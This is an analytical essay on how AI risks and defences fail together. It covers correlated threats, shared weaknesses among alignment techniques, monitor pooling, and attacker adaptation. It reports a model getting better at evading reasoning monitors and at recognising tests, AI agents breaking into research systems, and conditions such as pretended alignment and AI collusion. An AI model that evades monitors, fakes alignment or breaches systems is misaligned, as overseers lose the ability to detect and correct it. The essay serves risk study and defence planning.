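When incidents happen at the same time, victims compete for help responding to them, which can make losses worse even if the incidents have nothing else in common. For example, two companies that suffer unrelated AI incidents in the same week might both need the same small group of security specialists. Insurers see the same effect in the demand surge after a hurricane, and investors saw it in the forced selling of 2008.

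When threats arrive together and defences also fail together, the two effects multiply. Suppose two threats each have a 5% chance of striking in a year, and each has its own defence, which fails 10% of the time. Each threat then gets through in 0.5% of years, whatever the dependence between the two threats or between the two defences. The table shows how often both get through.

| | Defences fail independently | Defences always fail together |
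|---|---|---|
| Threats strike independently | Once in 40,000 years | Once in 4,000 years |
| Threats always strike together | Once in 2,000 years | Once in 200 years |

Making the defences independent reduces joint failures by a factor of ten in both rows, so it helps even a planner who does not know whether the threats are linked.

### One model, several dangerous capabilities

OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in November 2026 and described its tests of them in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to the ratings that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold, one level lower, for biological and chemical capabilities. Astra also reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

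According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance.

These are a company's ratings of its own products, but there is some independent evidence on biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found Astra highly capable in biology, though its results showed a mix of gains and losses compared with earlier models, not a clear jump. One model can therefore raise both cyber and biological risk.

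Safeguards on one company's service also do not stop others from gaining similar abilities. OpenAI at first gave some of its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that within months, other companies had released models that anyone can download and run, and that OpenAI described their cyber capabilities as only a few months behind the most advanced ones. Many attackers could become more capable at about the same time, and so could defenders. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said an AI agent found 13 security problems on his personal website in about 15 minutes and spent another hour addressing them.

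The release of one AI model could make both cyberattacks and biological attacks more likely, but the attacks could happen years apart. Besides a capable model, an attack needs someone with a motive, the right materials or access, and enough time. A hacker might use a new model within days, whereas a biological attack would require laboratory work that could take much longer and might never succeed.

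Records of misuse fit this more cautious view. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* describes misuse that Anthropic says it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fell into seven areas, including cyber operations and biological misuse, and the people behind them ranged from spyware vendors to state-sponsored propagandists. One company's models had attracted several kinds of misuse, but from different people with different aims. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and had disrupted them, so its account does not show how often such attempts would succeed or whether successes would cluster in time.

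Uncertainty about how much a new model helps attackers creates some dependence between threats by itself. Suppose a cyberattack and a biological attack each have a yearly probability of 1%. There is a 50% chance that a new model raises both probabilities to 9%, and otherwise it changes neither. Each attack then has an average probability of 5%. Even if the attacks are independent once the model's effect is known, the probability that both happen in a given year is 0.41%, compared with 0.25% for two independent threats of 5%. A much stronger link would need another cause, such as a group that attempts both attacks or an attacker who waits for a crisis before striking.

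### An example with three threats

An example with three hypothetical threats shows how dependence affects the choice of defence. Each threat has a 5% chance of striking in any year. In the dependent version, one year in ten is bad, perhaps because someone has stolen a powerful model, and each threat then has a 32% chance of striking. In the other nine years, each has a 2% chance. Each threat's average chance is still 5%, and the threats strike independently of each other within a good year or a bad one.

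| Threats that strike in a year | Independent | With bad years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 87.9% |
| One | 13.5% | 9.6% |
| Two | 0.71% | 2.2% |
| Three | 0.0125% | 0.33% |

Two or more threats strike in 2.5% of years, compared with 0.7% if the threats were independent, and all three strike in the same year 26 times as often as they would if independent. Yet the correlation between any two threats is only 0.17, and years in which no threat strikes are slightly more common than under independence. About 96% of the years in which two or more threats strike are bad years.

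Now suppose responders can deal with only one incident a year, so a second one overloads them. The next table compares several possible improvements. In the row for extra capacity, responders can deal with two incidents.

| Option | Reduction in incidents | Years in which responders are overloaded |
|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 2.5% |
| Halve one threat | 17% | 1.8% |
| Cut all three threats by a sixth | 17% | 1.8% |
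| Remove one threat, in ordinary years only | 12% | 2.45% |
| Halve the frequency of bad years | 30% | 1.3% |
| Add capacity for a second incident | None | 0.33% |

The options have different costs, which the example leaves out, so the table does not rank them by value.

A planner could halve one threat with a tailored defence, or cut all three by a sixth with a broad defence or three weaker tailored ones. Both options prevent the same number of incidents and leave responders overloaded about equally often, so spreading the improvement evenly has no advantage here. With larger improvements, spreading is slightly worse. Removing one threat altogether leaves responders overloaded in 1.1% of years, compared with 1.2% when all three are cut by a third, because removing a threat leaves only one pair that can coincide instead of three.

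A defence that works only in ordinary years hardly reduces the frequency of overload, though it would look effective in the records because it prevents 12% of all incidents. A different defence that prevented the same number of incidents by lowering the chance of one threat from 32% to 14% in bad years would reduce the frequency of overload to 1.7%. Planners should therefore check whether a defence has ever been used in conditions where several threats are likely to strike.

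Halving the frequency of bad years works better than the other preventive options, mainly because it prevents more incidents. Cutting all three threats by 30% would do about as well, also leaving about 1.3% of years overloaded. The case for dealing with the common factor therefore depends on whether one measure, such as securing a model against theft, costs less than strengthening three separate defences.

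Extra capacity gives the lowest figure in the last column but prevents no incidents. At least one threat still strikes in 12% of years, and responders can only limit the harm. The annual figures also overstate the strain on responders if incidents are short. If each incident takes a month to deal with and the dates are random, two in the same year overlap only about 16% of the time. A shared cause could make the dates much closer together.

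All these results depend on the invented bad years. If the planner knew only that each threat has a 5% chance of striking in a given year, two or more could strike in 0% to 7.5% of years. Defences with capacity for two incidents could still be overloaded in up to 5% of years, because all three threats might always strike together. Only capacity for three would rule out overload however the threats are related. A planner can therefore use a stress test to find out what would happen if all three struck at once.

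### What one incident did to capacity

There is little evidence on how many AI incidents responders could handle at once, but one case suggests that a single incident can keep them busy for weeks. After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, the company paused work in its research clusters that let models run code or use tools with internet access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security standards required substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays. In mid-August, many tasks involving OpenAI's next model were still waiting for engineers to move them to safer systems, and the company gave priority to safety and alignment work.

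A second serious incident in those weeks would probably have needed some of the same engineers, but none occurred to test this. Part of the delay came from OpenAI's concern about the new model's abilities, so the delay does not measure the effect of the July incident alone.

Automation can add capacity. Help Net Security reports that AI systems at OpenAI sort almost all security alerts before a human analyst sees them, though people remain responsible for decisions with serious consequences. Those decisions are therefore more likely to be the bottleneck than sorting alerts. Automation can also create a new common weakness, because if many companies use the same AI model to sort alerts, an attack that it misclassifies could get past all of them.

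### Shared weaknesses in AI safety techniques

Defence in depth means using several layers of protection, so that one can work when another fails. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* uses this approach and covers alignment (training models to behave as intended), isolated environments, safeguards that block dangerous activity, and monitoring.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows why adding layers of defence may not reduce risk. Suppose ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time, and a disaster requires all ten to fail. The chance of disaster is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together, in which case nine of the techniques add no protection.

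Even a small shared weakness can make the calculation far too optimistic. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a condition that disables every technique, and that the techniques otherwise fail independently. If each technique fails 10% of the time overall, three techniques all fail together 1.07% of the time, and ten do so 1.00% of the time. The shared condition sets a floor on the failure rate, much as correlation sets a floor on the risk in an insurance pool.

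Dung and Mai then considered seven alignment techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them:

- developers are unwilling to accept the cost of safety, such as weaker performance;
- AI capabilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps;
- models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned;
- AI systems collude with one another;
- narrow training on a harmful task causes wider misbehaviour;
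- checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it;
- models draw dangerous lessons from alignment training.

The table gives the number of conditions that could defeat each technique, according to Dung and Mai's own summary.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the better ones | 5 |
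| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) | Another AI supplies ratings, following written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | AIs argue opposing sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers alter a model's internal representations of ideas such as honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, whose joint work trains a stronger one | 2 |
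| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share five failure conditions, so using all three would add less protection than their number suggests. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. If developers can combine them in one system, which nobody has yet shown, the two would cover every failure condition except dangerous lessons from alignment training.

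Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often favour techniques that fail in different circumstances from existing ones, even if they fail more often than the alternatives. Suppose an existing defence fails 10% of the time. Adding a second that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, leaves a 5% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, leaves a 2% chance. Scientist AI and iterated amplification share few failure conditions with RLHF, but Dung and Mai doubt that private companies will adopt them because they would probably be expensive or produce less capable models.

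The counts identify possible common factors but do not measure correlation. Two techniques that share five very unlikely conditions may be safer together than two that share one likely condition. Dung and Mai call the analysis highly exploratory, and some of their judgements conflict. In the table they treat iterated amplification as safe from pretended alignment and collusion, but elsewhere they write that it may be prone to both.

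Experiments give more direct evidence of shared failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated a well-known test of whether independently written programs fail on the same inputs. Five AI coding agents, using 23 models between them, wrote 48 programs from one specification, and the researchers found substantial common failures. The paper also cites evidence that the errors of different models become more correlated as the models become more capable. Switching to another supplier may therefore give less protection in future than it does now.

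Safeguards can fail together without sharing a design. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that safeguards around one model shared failures. However, 71% of the association between their failures reflected how hard each behaviour was to obtain from the unprotected model, though the cause remains unproven.

Layers can also fail separately. When SecureBio turned off the external filters on an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, the model rarely refused one set of prohibited biology requests. Versions with the full safeguards refused them throughout. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters. This is good evidence that one layer made up for a weakness in another on this test. SecureBio found that weakness only because it tested the model without the filters.

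More capable models may also weaken several defences at once. Thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If these trends continue, pre-release tests and later monitoring could both become less reliable as the models become more dangerous.

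In finance, protection that is weakest when the danger is greatest creates wrong-way risk. AIG's insurance on mortgage securities had this problem because the event that led to claims also drained AIG's cash. In the three-threat example, a defence that fails 10% of the time in both bad and ordinary years lets a given threat through in 0.5% of years. If it fails half the time in bad years and 5.6% of the time in ordinary ones, its average failure rate is the same, but the threat gets through in 1.7% of years.

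### Monitors that make the same mistakes

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) analyses shared errors mathematically. Nagaraj and Lee are Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity. They chose the paper's numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from real AI systems.

In one of their models, an operator averages the readings of several identical monitors watching an AI agent. The errors of any two monitors have a correlation of r. The variance of the average error follows the pooling formula from the beginning, with monitors in place of insured risks, so it also has a minimum that adding monitors cannot lower. With r = 0.5, ten monitors reduce the variance by 45%, and no number can reduce it by more than 50%. With r = 0.9, which might describe monitors that all read the same activity log, ten reduce it by only 9%.

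Nagaraj and Lee point out that this floor slows detection but does not prevent it. A blind spot is worse because it can prevent detection entirely. Suppose every monitor counts how many files a coding agent deletes, but not which ones. If the agent switches from deleting temporary files to deleting important ones at the same rate, adding more of these monitors will not help detect the change, but a single monitor that records file names would.

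Averaging is also vulnerable to an attacker who takes over some of the monitors. An operator who fears this can use the median reading instead, which a few false values cannot move very far. When no monitor has been compromised, however, the median is less precise. With many independent, normally distributed errors, its variance is about 57% higher than that of the average.

Monitors also have to be fast. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, a faulty trading agent takes 20 seconds to reach its borrowing limit. Monitors that check every tenth of a second need about 3.5 seconds on average to gather enough evidence of a fault. If they check every 30 seconds, the same formula gives about 17 minutes, long after the agent reaches its limit.

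OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. Help Net Security reports that staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This process could interrupt an intrusion that takes days, but not an action that takes seconds. The monitoring also adds an estimated 20% to the computing it covers.

### Attackers respond to defences

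Attackers can look for the weakest target, whereas a hurricane does not change course because one stretch of coast has better sea walls. This makes the insurance comparison less reliable. It also affects defence in depth, because an attacker can search for a route through every layer, which random accidents would seldom open. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, combined several weaknesses, including unknown software flaws and leaked passwords.

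In the three-threat example, halving one threat lowered the frequency of overload from 2.5% to 1.8%, assuming that the attackers it stopped did nothing else. If they all switched to the other two threats, the number of incidents would not fall, and responders would still be overloaded in about 2.5% of years. If half of them switched, this would fall to 2.1%. A broad defence leaves attackers fewer alternatives.

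Nagaraj and Lee also analyse an attacker who can target either one organisation or an AI model that many organisations share. Suppose the attacker would gain $20 million from the single organisation and $1 million from each user of the shared model, but attacking the shared model costs $100 million more. The shared model is then the better target if it has more than 120 users. If the provider spends enough on security to raise the extra cost to $200 million, the threshold rises to 220. In this analysis, concentration among AI providers makes a deliberate attack more likely, as well as spreading the effects of an accidental fault.

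Better detection can move attackers towards undetectable actions. Suppose attackers have a fixed amount of effort, and the harm from each kind of action grows with the square root of the effort put into it. If detectable and undetectable actions are equally rewarding, attackers divide their effort equally between them. If better monitoring then halves the return from detectable actions, attackers put 80% of their effort into undetectable ones. Harm from undetectable actions rises by 26%, although total harm falls by 21%.

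Better monitoring is therefore still worthwhile in this case, unless undetectable harm is more than about 2.6 times as bad as the same amount of detectable harm. Nagaraj and Lee emphasise the increase in undetectable harm, but this result depends on attackers' total effort being fixed. Some attackers might give up if their usual methods stopped working.

### What defences lack that portfolios have

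Spreading a budget over many defences is different from diversifying investments. An investor who fears a fall in house prices can sell half their mortgage bonds, which halves the loss if the bonds default. A government cannot sell its exposure to biological attacks, and it cannot quickly retrain network engineers as virologists. If it moves half its biodefence budget to other threats, it is still fully exposed to biological attacks and has less protection against them.

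Insurers can also use the same capital to cover different kinds of losses, because all the losses are in money. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI harm has no equivalent to this shared capital. The closest is probably flexible response capacity, such as cash reserves or emergency staff who can help in many kinds of crisis. Even this has limits, since a hospital bed cannot help repair a power grid.

Capital also works best when money can compensate for the loss. Nagaraj and Lee show that, in their model, monitoring makes no difference when harm is irreversible as soon as it happens. If such events occur at an average rate of Λ a year, the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − e^(−ΛT), regardless of the number of monitors. At a rate of 1% a year, the chance over ten years is 9.5%, and only prevention can reduce it, by lowering Λ.

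Nagaraj and Lee's conclusion follows almost directly from their assumptions that the event takes no time and that monitoring does not affect how often it occurs. They acknowledge that monitoring becomes useful again if there is a delay between starting an action and completing it. A bank can create such a delay by holding large payments for a day. A disease outbreak also takes time to spread, so a fast response can prevent many deaths even though each death is irreversible. Planners therefore need to know how much time they would have to act as well as whether the harm is permanent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has separate arguments for reversible and irreversible threats.

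Loss records are as weak a guide to dependence here as they are for insurers. Even with the bad years in the three-threat example, two threats have a 60% chance of never striking in the same year over 20 years, compared with 86% if they were independent. AI systems also change so quickly that incidents from a few years ago involved much less capable models.

Nagaraj and Lee identify a bias in incident records that more data of the same kind would not remove. Most attackers want money and choose ordinary targets, so they produce most of the recorded incidents. Someone who wanted to cause as much damage as possible might attack a shared system instead, and a thousand cases of fraud would be little help in estimating how often that will happen. Nagaraj and Lee therefore favour stress tests based on an assumed disaster over estimates from past incidents.

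### Concentrated spending and broad defences

Dependence between threats is not a reason to spread money evenly if one defence is much better than the rest. Suppose a budget could halve one of the three threats or cut either of the others by 5%, and that spending a fraction of the budget on a threat achieves the same fraction of the reduction. Spending everything on the first threat prevents 17% of incidents and leaves responders overloaded in 1.8% of years. Dividing the money equally prevents about 7% of incidents and leaves them overloaded in 2.2% of years.

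The argument is even stronger if one threat could kill millions of people and the others would mainly cost money, because preventing that threat may then matter more than preventing any combination of the others. The example counts all incidents equally, but a planner should weigh them by severity.

Concentrating spending on one defence is less attractive if returns diminish, because the second million spent on it may then achieve less than the first million spent on another. It is also risky if the planner is unsure whether the favoured defence works, or if attackers can easily switch to a different threat. These conditions depend on the practical details of each defence and can't be determined from a copula.

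Broad defences avoid some of these problems. They leave attackers fewer alternatives and may protect against threats that nobody has predicted. But they can be a single point of failure. Suppose each of the three threats has a tailored defence that blocks it completely in nine years out of ten, and these defences fail independently. With the bad years included, two or more threats get through in the same year about once in 3,200 years. If one equally reliable broad defence replaces all three, each threat gets through as often as before, but two or more get through in the same year about once in 400 years.

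To match the tailored defences on this measure, the broad defence would have to fail in only 1.2% of years. That may be possible if it receives the money that would have paid for three separate systems. A broad defence that reliable would also let each threat through much less often than the tailored defences, which each fail in 10% of years.

AI companies already depend on broad defences, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests, which can protect against both cyber and biological misuse. OpenAI had to adjust how GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol refused high-risk requests after finding that they had become easier to trick, and thezvi describes the adjustment as only a partial remedy. A flaw in a new version of a model can therefore weaken protection against several threats at once, even if the previous version passed all its tests.

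Broad defences are also hard to fund because much of the benefit goes to others. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, each firm spends too little on prevention because it ignores the harm a breach would spread to other firms. The shortfall is largest for firms whose breaches could spread to the most other firms, which gives governments a reason to regulate or subsidise security at the main AI providers.

Planners can also put tailored defences behind a broad one. If each defence independently fails 10% of the time, two or more of the three threats get through about once in 32,000 years. This costs more and depends on the tailored defences working when the broad one has failed. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If one model runs both the broad defence and the tailored ones, a single attack that deceives it could disable them all.
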